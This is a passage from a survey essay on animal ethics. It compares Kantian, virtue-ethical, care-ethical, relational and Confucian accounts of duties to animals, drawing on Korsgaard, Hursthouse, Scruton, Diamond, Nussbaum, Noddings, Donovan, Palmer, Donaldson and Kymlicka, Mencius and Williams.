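Kahn reports a more extreme example from Korsgaard, in which you are about to permanently lose your ability to reason and can decide now whether someone will torture you afterwards. Avoiding that pain cannot serve your rational agency, because you will have none by then. Korsgaard thinks that anyone who said the torture didn't matter would be lying or deceiving themselves.

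Kahn disagrees. He teaches a similar thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which someone will erase your memories and then torture you, and he says that only a handful of his students think they should be afraid. This is weak evidence, because losing your memories is different from losing your reason, as Kahn accepts, and a student who expects the victim to be somebody else may still think the torture matters. His point about corpses is better. Many people care what happens to their own body after death without valuing corpses as such. Similarly, someone might dread the torture because the victim used to be a rational person, without being committed to valuing a hen.

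Korsgaard also says that nothing in her argument suggests that people value their animal nature only because it belongs to a rational being. She thinks this restriction would be arbitrary. Birch answers that even if it is arbitrary, it does not follow that rational action is impossible with it. Kahn adds that Korsgaard's original argument does support the restriction. If the power of rational choice is the condition of everything else's goodness, then the interests people have as animals are good only because they belong to rational choosers. Korsgaard could avoid this conclusion by giving up that claim and saying that things are good because they are good for sentient creatures, which is closer to what she says in *Fellow Creatures*. She would then rely less on the argument that originally persuaded other Kantians. In her symposium summary, she says that the passive aspect rests simply on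 being a creature for whom things can be good or bad, but that is the claim her critics dispute.

Sebo (2005) argues in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals* that the orthodox position gives even humans only indirect moral status in many of their activities, because it treats rationality, but not animality, as an end in itself. A Kantian might reply that adults choose what to eat and whom to sleep with, and that others must respect those choices. But this reply does not cover a baby's pain, so the Kantian faces the same problem about infants that Carruthers did.

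### Objections to other steps

Chignell (2020), in a review titled *Fellow Creatures*, questions Korsgaard's step from valuing one's own good to valuing that of other animals. Korsgaard says that people treat their own good as important simply because it is good for them, so consistency requires them to treat an animal's good the same way. Chignell replies that a person might instead treat it as important because it is *theirs*. Consistency would then require only that a dog treat its own good as important, which a dog cannot do in the relevant sense. This reply may prove too much, since a selfish person could use it to ignore a neighbour's good, although the neighbour, unlike a dog, can at least make the same claim on their own behalf.

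Chignell's other objection separates humans from dogs more clearly. Korsgaard admits that something can be good for a creature without being good absolutely, and that a rational being has to take it as good absolutely. A Kantian could therefore say that only beings who can take something as good absolutely have moral standing, rather than every being who has a good. Since Korsgaard thinks value comes from valuing, it would be natural for her to give special standing to those who can confer it.

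In *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2021) argues that Korsgaard's reasoning fails before it reaches animals. Korsgaard assumes that people who act rationally see their ends as good from everyone's point of view. He says this could mean two things. Other people might agree that anyone in my position would have reason to want what I want. Or they might think that my getting it is good, so that they have some reason to help me or at least stay out of my way. Acting rationally may commit me to expecting the first, but Korsgaard needs the second. In his example, two people each plan to take the other's poorly guarded belongings. Each can see that the other's plan makes sense, but this gives neither of them a reason to cooperate.

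Philosophers who share Korsgaard's constructivism, the view that value comes from valuing, have made a similar criticism of *Fellow Creatures*. *What Can a Constructivist Say About Animal Ethics* (2023) argues that she claims more than a consistent constructivist can. It recommends a version of constructivism inspired by David Hume, in which people can still defend substantial positions about animals but must start from values they happen to hold.

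If Godfrey-Smith is right, Korsgaard's argument establishes no duties to people either. Sebo, who reviewed *Fellow Creatures*, is also sceptical that valuing anything commits a person to valuing everyone. But he thinks that anyone who accepts the argument for humans should accept it for animals. Birch and Kahn deny this, because they think a rational agent could value their own rational nature without placing independent value on sentience. Their objection matters more to a convinced Kantian, because it leaves duties to humans in place and removes only those to animals.

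### Other Kantian routes to animals

In *Kant on Duties Regarding Nonrational Nature* (1998), Allen Wood keeps rational nature as the basis of all duties but rejects the assumption that people can respect it only in beings who fully possess it. He argues that respecting rational nature also requires respecting beings who have it potentially, once had it, or have parts of it. Many animals have desires and preferences, which he considers fragments of rational nature. Tormenting a dog therefore shows contempt for rational nature, regardless of how it affects the tormentor's character.

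Unlike Kant's, Wood's view does not depend on human psychology, and it protects infants in the same way as animals. But its account of pain is odd, since a dog's pain seems bad because of how it feels to the dog rather than because of any connection to reason. It is also uncertain how much protection a fragment deserves when protecting it conflicts with the interests of a fully rational being.

Other Kantians add a second source of value. In *A direct Kantian duty to animals*, Cholbi (2014) defends a dualistic theory that allows direct duties to animals while keeping a distinct moral standing for rational nature. This theory does not need to show that rational choice presupposes the value of animals. But someone who starts with Kant's theory needs an independent reason to accept the second kind of value.

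More recently, Kahn (2024), in *Kantian Ethics and our Duties to Nonhuman Animals*, keeps Kant's rule about rational beings but advocates rejecting the premise that nonhuman animals are nonrational. McLear describes evidence that might support this. Researchers gave animals difficult patterns to tell apart and let them skip to a new trial to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer. Dolphins, chimpanzees, monkeys and rats skipped the hard trials in much the same way as humans who reported feeling uncertain. McLear suggests that these animals can control their own thinking even if they cannot think about it as theirs. This would extend Kantian moral consideration to them only if such control is enough for Kantian rationality. Kant required the capacity to act on a moral law, and skipping a hard trial does not show that an animal has this capacity.

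Müller thinks Kantians should drop the requirement of a shared moral law. In his view, Korsgaard keeps it for duties to humans, so the duties she describes are owed to animals in name only. Animals help determine what those duties require but have no authority to make them binding. Kant would have called these duties to oneself concerning animals. Korsgaard can reply that people owe a duty to anyone whom a moral law gives a claim, including those who did not make the law. Much of this dispute is about what "owing" means, but it affects how strong the duties are, as the answers to the five questions show.

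### Kant's answers and Korsgaard's

| Question | Kant | Korsgaard |
|---|---|---|
| Is cruelty wrong? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it wrong the animal? | No, it violates a duty to oneself | Yes, though Müller disputes that her argument shows this |
| Are painless killing and use limited? | Slightly; eating meat is permissible | Yes; no meat or experiments, and conditions on pets and working animals |
| Do equal interests count equally? | No | She denies that humans matter more, but also rejects many comparisons |
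| Must large resources go to animals? | No | Left open; numbers alone cannot decide |

Unlike many people who oppose factory farming, Korsgaard thinks it is wrong to eat even humanely farmed animals. She accepts keeping working animals and pets only if their lives are compatible with their own good and social institutions protect them from depending entirely on one person's will. Birch sees a tension in her view, because she permits owners to neuter pets on the grounds that they can give them good lives in other respects, and a farmer could defend slaughter in the same way. Korsgaard can reasonably answer that neutering is acceptable when the owner provides effective substitutes for what the animal loses, whereas nothing can substitute for a pig's life. She thinks life itself is a good for an animal, so even painless killing deprives it of that good.

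Korsgaard's view on whether animals' claims have the same weight as people's is harder to classify. She believes that everything good is good for someone, so there is no neutral standpoint from which to rank a human above a squirrel. That rules out the usual claim of human superiority, but it differs from Singer's claim that equal amounts of suffering count equally. Müller doubts that she can give the claims of animals and people equal weight. He imagines someone who has started a vegetable garden and would have to neglect it to help a person in need. Consistency gives the gardener a reason to finish the project, but the person in need has a stronger claim. Müller argues that if duties to animals rest on an agent's consistency in valuing themselves, those duties should give way too. Korsgaard would answer that consistency shows us that the animal matters but doesn't make it matter, much as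 a proof can show that a claim is true without making it true. It is less clear that she can say this while also holding that value comes from valuing.

Because of the same view of value, she cannot add up benefits to different animals. Someone choosing between ten elephants and ten million ants could not decide by comparing totals. Sebo questions this because a total could get its value from what is good for each individual. He also objects that she offers no clear way to settle conflicts between duties. She opposes remaking nature to eliminate predation, partly because replacing wild animals with others does not benefit the existing ones. Her theory gives animals strong protection against human use but leaves open how much people should spend on helping them.

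Kant and Korsgaard agree on the first question but on little else. Anyone who reports "the Kantian verdict", or builds a model in which a Kantian delegate gives animals no weight, needs to say which of them they mean. Someone with, say, 20% credence in Kantian ethics must still divide it between the two views. If they are persuaded by Birch's objection to premise 2*, they should give Korsgaard's version a smaller share, unless they think Wood, Cholbi or Müller offers a better Kantian argument for duties to animals.

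## Virtue ethics on cruelty, compassion and the use of animals

Kant and Carruthers settle what kind of being an animal is before they ask how people should treat it, whereas virtue ethicists begin with character. Their view, which goes back to Aristotle, is that the right thing to do is what a person of good character would do in the circumstances. A virtue is a settled trait, such as compassion or honesty, that leads someone to act well for the right reasons. It takes judgement as well as warm feeling. For example, someone too squeamish to kill a bird that their cat has mauled is not yet fully compassionate.

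Rosalind Hursthouse (2011), in *Virtue Ethics and the Treatment of Animals*, explains that in virtue ethics each virtue and vice supplies a rule for action, such as "do what is compassionate" or "do not do what is cruel". Anyone who knows what "cruel" means knows that a person can be cruel to a mouse but not to a stone, so nobody has to establish the mouse's moral status before applying the rule.

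### Why Hursthouse sets moral status aside

Hursthouse (2006), in *Applying Virtue Ethics to Our Treatment of the Other Animals*, argues that sorting things by moral status gives poor guidance. If only persons have it, dogs, oak trees and wastepaper all fall into one class and come under the same rules. If all sentient beings have it, the class includes both cockroaches and people, and philosophers start ranking its members. She accuses Singer and Regan of such ranking when they let a person's life outweigh a hen's.

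She objects to ranking because a difference can matter without making anyone superior. Men and women differ in ways that sometimes affect how others should treat them, but neither outranks the other. She also imagines escaping from a burning house while her cat is still inside. If the risk were fairly low and nobody depended on her, going back for him might be a good decision, even though most rankings would put her far above him.

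In the later essay, Hursthouse compares favouring one's own species to favouring one's own family. A parent may give a birthday party for their own child and not for the neighbour's, but may not ignore a neighbour's child who is alone and in distress. Similarly, someone may leave a dog in a burning building to save a baby, but not to get to a birthday party on time.

These arguments are more effective against ranking animals than against the claim that animals count morally. DeGrazia (2009), in *Moral Vegetarianism*, holds that explaining why cruelty is wrong requires giving sentient animals at least some moral status. Hursthouse comes close to granting this when she says that the good of other animals is worth protecting for its own sake. Her view doesn't rank animals, but it still seems to require that they have moral standing.

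### Compassion, temperance and factory-farmed meat

Hursthouse begins her argument about meat by honestly acknowledging that factory farms cause enormous suffering, which it would be callous to shrug off. She argues that the suffering is also unnecessary for people who have plenty of other food, so the farms are cruel, and compassionate people do not willingly take part in cruelty. This applies even to shoppers who never touch a hen. By comparison, Hursthouse says she could not call herself just if she owned no slaves but enjoyed the fruits of slave labour.

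Hursthouse's argument avoids a difficulty for some utilitarians. One person's supermarket purchase probably affects no farm animal, so it is hard to condemn under a theory that judges each act by its own results. Singer had to add an indirect form of utilitarianism to condemn it. Hursthouse needs only the claim that a compassionate person would not want to be party to the practice.

Temperance adds a reason that concerns the eater's own desires. Aristotle's temperate person enjoys food, drink and sex in ways that fit with health and with all the other virtues. Hursthouse admits that meat gives her great pleasure, but thinks it is greedy to pursue this pleasure when compassion counts against it. She also thinks trawling is so destructive and wasteful that buying cheap fresh fish is self-indulgent, whether or not fish feel pain.

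Temperance alone cannot show that eating meat is wrong. Halwani (2020), in *Temperance and Eating Meat*, assumes that eating factory-farmed meat is immoral and then asks how a temperate person would feel about it. He adds that different views of animals lead to different conceptions of temperance. Alvaro (2017), in *Ethical Veganism, Virtue, and Greatness of the Soul*, uses the virtues to argue for veganism, while other philosophers argue that the same virtues would lead people in rich societies to eat some animals. Hursthouse herself allows exceptions, since nobody would think badly of a traveller stranded in the Australian outback who killed a rabbit to avoid starving.

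### Scruton on hunting and traditional farming

The English philosopher Roger Scruton (1996), in *Animal rights and wrongs*, reaches very different conclusions with much of the same vocabulary. He thinks moral reasoning has four sources. The moral law, which consists of rights and duties between persons, takes precedence. Virtue comes next, and then sympathy, which leads people to weigh joys and sufferings in a roughly utilitarian way. Sympathy may compete with piety, by which he means humility and gratitude towards a world that people did not make.

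Scruton argues that animals have no rights under the moral law, because if they had, the fox would have a duty to respect the chicken's right to life. But he holds that people take on duties to animals they have made dependent on them. He therefore thinks it is worse to keep tame rats for a terrier to kill than to let the terrier kill wild ones, even if the rats suffer equally.

Scruton condemns dogfights and bear-baiting because the spectators enjoy the suffering. He also condemns battery farms, and says that anyone who can look at caged pigs without wanting to pull down the walls has forgotten what it is to be a living animal. But he defends eating animals raised on pasture. He also defends angling, though he accepts that a hooked fish feels pain and fear. He argues that the angler enjoys the contest, not the pain, and that the suffering is "necessary" in the sense that removing it would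 destroy the sport. He defends fox-hunting more cautiously. He thinks the hounds kill quickly, but he takes the fox's fear seriously and says the case remains open.

The two philosophers agree about more than their conclusions suggest. Hursthouse accepts that if justice strictly concerns rights, it applies only to persons. Both condemn factory farming, and she praises his remark that feeding meat products to cattle, which led to mad cow disease, was contrary to piety.

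Scruton and Hursthouse disagree about pleasures that cause an animal to suffer. Scruton thinks such a pleasure is vicious only if the person delights in the suffering or does not care about it. Hursthouse thinks an act is cruel whenever its purpose does not justify the suffering, whatever the person feels, and that causing suffering for pleasure can itself be a vice. So a considerate angler who regrets the fish's pain meets Scruton's standard but may not meet Hursthouse's.

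Scruton's test looks too weak by his own standards. He says that pain is just as necessary to a bullfight and that spectators may admire only the matador's skill, yet he finds it hard to accept a practice that so thoroughly disregards the bull. To condemn bullfighting but accept angling, he has to ask whether each sport is worth the suffering, which is Hursthouse's question. But she doesn't explain how to weigh the two, and he can cite friendships, clean rivers and protected woodland as benefits.

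### Diamond on what people do not eat

In *Eating Meat and Eating People*, Cora Diamond (1978), a vegetarian, argues that Singer and Regan defend animals badly. She starts from the fact that people do not eat their dead, even when someone has died in a car accident and the flesh might be excellent. The dead person can no longer suffer or be killed. Relatives would be distressed, but only because of what it means to eat a person. If only the interests of living beings mattered, a vegetarian should be happy to eat a cow killed by lightning, and reluctance to eat a dead human would be mere squeamishness.

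In Diamond's account, people see one another as "not something to eat". This is part of their idea of a human being, not an inference from facts about human capacities, and they learn it partly by sitting at tables where people eat animals. Similarly, a two-day-old baby gets a funeral and a puppy does not, and comparing their capacities would not explain why. People also name their pets and let them into the house, and someone who ate their pets would not have pets in the usual sense. On this view, an animal's suffering gives people reasons because of how they already relate to the animal. *Fellow Creatures in Diamond's Moral Philosophy* describes her alternative to equal-interests reasoning, which is to see animals as fellow creatures who share a mortal life with us.

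Diamond notices the obvious danger that people in a slave society might learn what a slave is in much the same way. She doesn't think it works quite like that, but she leaves the matter there. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, rejects this style of argument. He defends moral individualism, the view that how people should treat an individual depends on that individual's own characteristics, and he denies that sharing a human form of life is enough to give someone a higher status than any animal. Gleeson (2008), in *Eating Meat and Reading Diamond*, replies that being human has an important role in moral thinking, and that Diamond's essay helps to show this.

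Diamond's examples suggest that Singer's account leaves something out about the dead. They help less with pigs, because most people who eat pork already see a pig as something to eat. Diamond can invite them to see pigs differently, but she cannot show that they are being inconsistent, which is what Singer tries to do.

### Nussbaum's capabilities approach

Martha Nussbaum also draws on Aristotle, but she starts from the animal's life rather than the character of the person dealing with it. She helped develop the capabilities approach, a way to judge how well a country treats its people by what they are able to do and be. In *Justice for Animals* (2023), she extends it to all sentient animals. Rowlands, reviewing the book, quotes her description of the central capabilities as "core entitlements, closely comparable to a list of fundamental rights". These capabilities include life, health,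 bodily integrity, emotions, play and relationships with others.

What an animal needs depends on its species. Nussbaum, quoted by WellBeing International, aims to protect each animal's ability "to live a full species-characteristic form of life". A hen that felt no pain in a cage could still suffer an injustice, because it could not move about or live with other hens as hens do. In an article for the Denver Law Review, Nussbaum rejects what she calls the "So Like Us" approach, which favours animals that resemble humans, and the "Least Common Denominator" approach of utilitarians, who look mainly at pleasure and pain. *The Virtue of Wonder*, a review in the magazine Asterisk, illustrates her point with birdsong, which people do not fully appreciate if they value it only because it resembles human singing.

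Nussbaum gives animals claims of their own, which Hursthouse never quite does. Jamieson (2023), in *The right to strive in a changing world*, explains that Nussbaum calls these claims "imperfect rights" because animals hold them against humanity as a whole, imagined as able to act together, rather than against any particular person. She wants the law to make them enforceable. It is still unclear who must act when humanity does not act together.

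Predators are a further problem, since a tiger's form of life includes killing other animals that also have entitlements. In an earlier book, Nussbaum wrote of gradually replacing the natural with the just. Hursthouse calls that hope arrogant and thinks respect for wild animals means leaving them to live their own kind of life. Both philosophers appeal to what is good for an animal of its kind, but they disagree about whether people should intervene.

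### Is virtue ethics self-centred?

If tormenting a cat is wrong because a good person would not do it, the cat's pain seems to matter only because of the tormentor's character, as it did for Kant and Carruthers. *On a Failed Defense of Factory Farming* criticises a view of this kind held by the philosopher Timothy Hsiao. According to the paper, Hsiao holds that causing an animal needless suffering corrupts a person's character, or reveals that it is corrupt, only if that person is susceptible to such corruption. On this reading, his view makes an exception for people who are not susceptible, much as Kant's does.

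Hursthouse defines a cruel act without mentioning the agent's feelings. She describes experiments in which researchers hurt cats to find out how much pain would kill them. By her definition, the experiments were cruel even if the researchers regretted every one, because the knowledge was too trivial to justify the pain.

A broader objection is that virtue ethics seems to put oneself, or at least humans, first, because Aristotelians hold that everyone's final aim is to live a good human life. Hursthouse answers that each of us thinks about how to live our own life because it is the only one we can live, not because it is worth more than another person's or a cat's. A good life also includes compassion, and a compassionate person attends to whoever is suffering. Virtue can even require someone to die for others, and she sees nothing in the idea of courage that limits this to other humans.

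That is a good answer about motives, but a critic can still ask why compassion is a virtue. If it is a virtue only because it helps people flourish, animals merely benefit from a trait that exists for human purposes, as in Carruthers's theory. If it is a virtue because an animal's suffering is bad in itself, then the suffering is what makes cruelty wrong, and the appeal to character adds little to the explanation. Hursthouse's remarks about the good of other animals suggest the second answer. The objection applies more strongly to Scruton, who says that staging pain as a spectacle is wrong "because it displays and encourages a vicious character".

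### Does it only repeat local custom?

Hursthouse often tells readers to consult their own understanding of words like "callous". Someone who grew up among fox-hunters might do so and find nothing wrong with hunting foxes. Scruton admits that piety depends on tradition, and that Hindu and Western traditions disagree about whether eating meat is impious.

Hursthouse accepts that people mostly apply virtue words to how they treat one another, but says the same is true of "duty" and "rights", so every reformer faces this problem. She also thinks people can discover that a familiar word applies to their own habits. Someone who learned as a child not to be cruel may later find out how farmers keep hens and come to see their own meat-eating as greedy. Animal Ethics adds that any plausible virtue ethics will treat indifference to the suffering of others as a vice, and most societies that exploit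 animals already condemn such indifference in other settings.

Such criticism can draw on Scruton's own book. He writes that kindness restricted to one group or species is not kindness at all. Yet he also says that fish lie beyond natural sympathy because they are cold-blooded and slimy, and that people have an interest in keeping them at that distance. A critic can use the first remark against the second. But new facts about fish would not settle his dispute with Hursthouse, since he already grants that they suffer, so even someone certain that virtue ethics is correct could remain unsure whether to fish.

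### A farmer who kills painlessly

Scruton would approve of a farmer who raises a few pigs outdoors, looks after them well and kills them without pain or fear. He calls it "positively right" to eat animals whose comfortable lives depend on people eating them, and he thinks the age at which the farmer kills them is more an economic question than a moral one. That argument would also justify breeding humans for some useful purpose if their lives were pleasant. Scruton can reject that conclusion only because he has already placed persons under the moral law and animals outside it.

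Hursthouse's case against factory farming mostly does not apply to a farmer who is not cruel. She sees much truth in the idea that being alive is always a reason not to kill something, although she finds this hard to accept for every living thing. If the idea is right, killing for sport is always wrong, and killing for food needs a reason that outweighs the life taken. A poor farmer with children to feed has such a reason, but a rich farmer who simply likes bacon may not.

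Diamond has a friend much like this farmer. He shoots and butchers his own pigs with a neighbour's help, and his children take part and talk about it. Diamond says this is very different from picking a chicken breast out of a supermarket freezer. She adds that her comments on eating animals apply to some cases more than others, but she doesn't say that her friend is right.

Nussbaum has become stricter about killing animals for food. In her earlier essay *Beyond "Compassion and Humanity"*, she was not sure that people should ban all such killing if the animals lived healthy, free-ranging lives and died painlessly, though she worried about killing very young ones. In *Justice for Animals*, she argues that death harms an animal when it interrupts a life that the animal experiences as unfolding over time and values as such. She thinks all mammals and birds live this way, so a farmer who kills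 a pig wrongs it even if the pig dies painlessly. She suspects that many fish live only in the present, in which case killing them painlessly would not harm them, but the evidence for drawing the line there is weak.

### Answers to the five questions

| Question | Hursthouse | Scruton | Diamond | Nussbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is cruelty wrong? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it wrong the animal? | Its suffering is the reason, but she avoids talk of status | Yes, if people have made it dependent on them; otherwise unclear | Depends on how people relate to it | Yes |
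| Are painless killing and use limited? | Yes; sport is never a good enough reason | Only slightly, if the animal has a full life | Depends on the practice | Yes for mammals and birds, perhaps not for fish |
| Do equal interests count equally? | She rejects any general ranking | No | She rejects the comparison | Left open |
| Must large resources go to animals? | No fixed share | No | Left open | Probably |

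Hursthouse imagines a civil rights lawyer with little time for stray cats and a woman who runs a cat sanctuary with little time for politics. Both can be virtuous, provided each is glad of the other's work and willing to help when the chance comes. Nussbaum's theory leaves less choice about how to use resources, because it entitles every sentient animal to a decent minimum, and a great many wild animals fall far below it. Governments might have to take money from humans to help these animals. Nussbaum does not say how strong a mouse's claim is compared with a person's, so her theory sets no clear limit on how much they could take.

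## Care ethics and duties that depend on relationships

On Nussbaum's theory, a field mouse and a pet mouse have the same claim to a decent life. Many people would say that the pet's owner has to feed it but that nobody has to feed the field mouse. Relational theories try to justify this difference by holding that what people owe a being depends on their relationship to it as well as on what it can feel or do. Most people already think this way about humans. A father has to cook dinner for his own children but not for the children next door, though he must not hit any of them.

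A person's duty not to hit children does not depend on whose children they are. Relational theorists agree that relationships create extra duties, but they disagree about how much protection people owe to animals with which they have no relationship.

### Caring that needs a response

Care ethics grew out of Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982). Gilligan interviewed adolescent girls and found that they thought about moral problems more in terms of responsibilities and relationships than rules and rights. Noddings turned this way of thinking into a moral theory in *Caring* (1984). She bases ethics on the relation between someone who cares and someone cared for. The carer gives the other person her full attention and treats their needs as her own goals. The relation is complete only when the other person responds, as a baby does by settling in its mother's arms. People's reason to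 be moral is that they remember such relations as good and want to remain in them.

The need for a response also limits what people owe. Noddings thinks people must care for anyone they have or could have a relationship with, if that individual can respond. Relationships with more room to grow take priority. This lets her distinguish babies from animals without relying on reason or God, because a baby's responses will develop enormously while a cat's stay much the same. She also concludes that she has no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because she could not complete the relation without abandoning people already in her care, though she may choose to help.

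Noddings holds that people have one general duty to animals, which is not to inflict pain on them without justification. The duty arises because animals can respond to people's care: people who see an animal writhe feel an urge to stop its pain, and they can see when the pain stops. She accepts painful experiments if they are the only way to relieve human suffering. Any further duty depends on personal history. Her cat waits on the kitchen counter each morning for milk, and Noddings owes her milk and affection. Having loved cats, Noddings can't drive away a needy stray either, though someone who had never kept a cat might have no duty to it. She has no relationship with rats and doesn't want one, so if a rat came to the door she would "shoot it cleanly", though she would not torture it.

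Noddings permits people to eat animals that die without pain or terror. She argues that if everyone became vegetarian to save farm animals, hardly any would be left. This is a poor reply to someone who doesn't want to kill a particular chicken, because Noddings denies that people have obligations to animals as a class and says that morality concerns the individual in front of them. If a woman feeds a chicken every day and it runs to meet her, they already seem to have a relationship. Noddings quotes a saying among farm people that you shouldn't name an animal you are going to eat. Her theory supports this advice, but that suggests people can escape a duty by deliberately not getting to know the animal.

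Pip Seton Bennett rejects the claim, found in Noddings and other care ethicists, that an act is caring only if the recipient recognises it as caring. A nurse who turns an unconscious patient to prevent bedsores seems to be caring for him, although he may never know. If so, an animal's failure to recognise care is no reason to exclude the animal.

### Listening to the pig

Donovan, in *Animal Rights and Feminist Theory* (1990), accuses Noddings of "unexamined speciesism" for loving her pets while approving of eating meat. Donovan's own version of care ethics starts from Sara Ruddick's idea of "attentive love", which Ruddick describes as learning to ask others what they are going through. Animals cannot answer in words, but they scream, bite and run away. Donovan thinks anyone who pays attention knows that animals do not want people to kill, eat or torture them, and ought to act on that knowledge.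 She therefore rejects meat, hunting, fur, rodeos, circuses and testing cosmetics on animals.

In a later article in the Journal for Critical Animal Studies (2013), Donovan criticises French care theorists who allow some meat-eating. One of them, Anne Le Goff, discusses a woman who told Singer how much she loved animals and then offered him a ham sandwich. Singer thought her a hypocrite. Le Goff defends her, arguing that she shares a history with her dog but not with the pig. Donovan grants that the woman may owe more to her dog, but denies that this justifies killing the pig, and objects that Le Goff ignores the pig's wishes. Le Goff also praises Temple Grandin, an animal scientist who works to reduce animals' stress and suffering in slaughterhouses. Donovan replies that the cattle walk down the slaughterhouse ramp only because they do not know they will be killed.

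This reply goes beyond listening to animals. A frightened cow's cries are good evidence that it objects to what is happening, but a calm cow expresses no objection, so Donovan has to consider what it would want if it understood its situation. She says it does not matter whether animals have a clear idea of death, because they flee from whatever seems to threaten them. But an animal that dies without warning has nothing to flee from. Its death may still harm it, but anyone who says so is making a judgement about its interests, much as Scanlon's trustees would.

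Listening is also less helpful when animals want incompatible things. Julian Franklin, a critic whom Daniel Engster quotes, asked whether people should sympathise with the lion or the gazelle. Donovan thinks that people can usually avoid such choices, and the woman with the sandwich could let both the dog and the pig live. But a hospital with rats in its kitchen may have to choose.

### Making animals dependent

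Engster takes a position between Noddings and Donovan in *Care Ethics and Animal Welfare* (2006). He argues that everyone has needed care from other people and, by seeking it, has implied that people who can help should help humans in need. To be consistent, they must help others who make the same claim, including infants with severe cognitive disabilities who will never return the care. Animals do not generally need human care to survive, so this principle does not cover them. Engster thinks people should still sympathise with animals and not hurt them without good reason. He thinks someone who finds a cat drowning in a pond should pull it out, but he considers this less than a duty.

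People take on duties to an animal when they make it depend on them. Someone who keeps a cat in a city apartment is responsible for all its care, while a farmer with a barn cat may only need to give it water on hot days and a warm place to sleep in winter. Farmers have made their livestock dependent too, so Engster concludes that people must abolish factory farming, which involved more than eight billion chickens a year in the United States alone when he wrote. He thinks reasonable people can disagree about killing an animal that has lived well, because killing it goes against the aims of caring, but few farm animals would exist if people had no use for them.

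### Starving wild animals and neglected horses

The philosopher Clare Palmer also relies on dependence, but she gives all sentient animals firmer protection from harm. Her book *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010) contrasts two events, which the teaching notes *Clare Palmer, Animal Ethics in Context* summarise. In the first, about 10,000 wildebeest died trying to cross the Mara River in Kenya, 2,000 of them in one afternoon while tourists and camera crews watched. Nobody accused the onlookers of neglect. In the second, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals dealt with a farm where 114 horses were starving, dehydrated and infested with worms, and rescuers found 32 dead. The charity spent millions nursing horses back to health.

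A wildebeest and a horse can probably suffer in much the same way. If capacities were all that mattered, people would have as much reason to help one as the other. Palmer (2011) makes the same point about a house cat and a Scottish wildcat. She thinks capacities are important but are not the only thing that matters. According to the notes *Palmer, Chap 4*, they support a duty not to harm animals in any setting, although other considerations can override it. A duty to help requires some further connection. Palmer (2018), in *Should We Offer Assistance to Both Wild and Domesticated Animals?*, finds this connection where people have made animals vulnerable or dependent. People had bred the horses to live under human control and kept them on a farm they could not leave to look for food, whereas nobody had put the wildebeest in the river.

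On Palmer's view, people can owe help even to wild animals if they have set back those animals' interests. Suppose a herd of deer is starving after a hard winter. Walkers who find the deer may feed them but, on her view, do not have to. If the deer are starving because a new motorway has cut them off from their winter grazing, the people who built the road owe them help. Palmer is especially interested in animals in what she calls the "contact zone", such as city scavengers and animals displaced by urban sprawl.

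A drowning child is a harder case for Palmer, who denies that people are normally required to assist wild animals. Most people think a passer-by must rescue the child, even if they had nothing to do with its falling in. Palmer (2015) considers a related argument, that anyone who thinks people should help distant humans in need should also think they must help distant animals. She could reply that rich countries often helped to cause distant poverty, so aid is partly compensation. But that doesn't explain why the passer-by must rescue the child. To require the child's rescue and not the wildebeest's, she needs another difference between them, such as membership of a shared human society. She would then be relying on a tie that the passer-by did nothing to create.

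### Citizens, denizens and sovereign communities

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka start from the position that all sentient animals have basic rights that protect them from being killed or used for human purposes. They add further rights that depend on an animal's relationship to human society. Rights among humans already work this way. A tourist in Canada has the same right as a Canadian not to be murdered, but has no right to vote there. *Zoopolitan Citizenship* (2014) calls this reasoning "citizenship logic".

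Domestic animals are citizens in this theory, because people brought them into human society and bred them to live there. They cannot vote or sit on juries, but they have a right to stay, and governments must consider their interests when deciding what serves the public good. Crows, raccoons and other wild animals that live among people are "denizens", residents with only some of the rights and responsibilities of citizens. Animals in the wild belong to sovereign communities with rights to their own territory, so people may not clear a forest as if nobody lived there. Citizenship could entitle a sick dog to veterinary care that a sick fox in the forest could not claim.

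Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013) defend this scheme against Alasdair Cochrane and Oscar Horta, including on whether people should police nature. Sovereignty is a doubtful reason for leaving wild animals alone. States have a claim to run their own affairs partly because they can protect their members, but many wild animals starve or die of disease, and they have no government to help them. A more cautious reason for leaving them alone is that people understand ecosystems too poorly to intervene without doing further damage. But this reason would weaken as people learned more, whereas sovereignty is supposed to give wild animals a lasting claim to independence.

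Denizenship has a similar problem, because a city cannot hold foxes and pigeons to the rule against killing one another that it can apply to its foreign residents.

### Graded concern in Mencius

The Confucian philosopher Mencius defended a relational view in the fourth century BCE. In passage 7A45, he says that a good person is devoted to family, humane towards people in general, and caring towards other creatures. The word for this last attitude, *ai*, can mean love, but it can also mean being sparing with something. For Mencius, devotion to family leads to humaneness towards others, which leads to care for creatures, but concern does not become equal as it spreads. Blakeley's *Listening to the Animals* describes how Confucian ethics begins in family life and expands to society and then to nature.

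In another passage, 1A7, King Xuan of Qi sees a frightened ox being led to sacrifice, spares it, and orders a sheep to be used instead. His subjects think he is being stingy, but Mencius tells him that he acted from compassion and chose the sheep because he had not seen it. Donovan would want the king to go and look at the sheep. Mencius instead says that good people stay away from the kitchen because they cannot bear to eat an animal once they have heard its cries. He then asks why a king who can pity an ox does so little for his people. The king's pity is genuine, but Mencius is more interested in how it could help humans.

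### Favouring one's own species

Like Hursthouse, who compared species to family, the English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Human Prejudice* for some favouritism towards humans. He observed that when people hear a human is in a burning building, they treat that fact alone as a reason to help. Williams thought it was enough to justify this favouritism that humans matter more to us, and he did not claim that they matter more from a neutral point of view.

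Care ethicists have their own versions of this argument. Noddings says that treating species differently is not speciesism if the ways people can respond to them differ by species. Engster admits that his position is "blatantly speciesist", but defends it on the grounds that all humans need human care, whatever their race or sex. His argument shows who should help, but not that they should help only humans. A drowning man doesn't know who will come along, so he has to appeal to anyone who could help. If he also has to accept the claims of others with a similar need, as Engster says, a cat drowning beside him seems to have a claim too.

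Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against Singer and Julian Savulescu, two critics who compare partiality towards humans with racism. Williams pointed out that racists usually offer excuses for their preference, such as false claims about intelligence, whereas "he's a human being" seems to need no further support. This is a real difference in how people reason, but it does not settle whether the preference is justified, because a racist who dropped the excuses and said only "they are not my people" would not have a better case.

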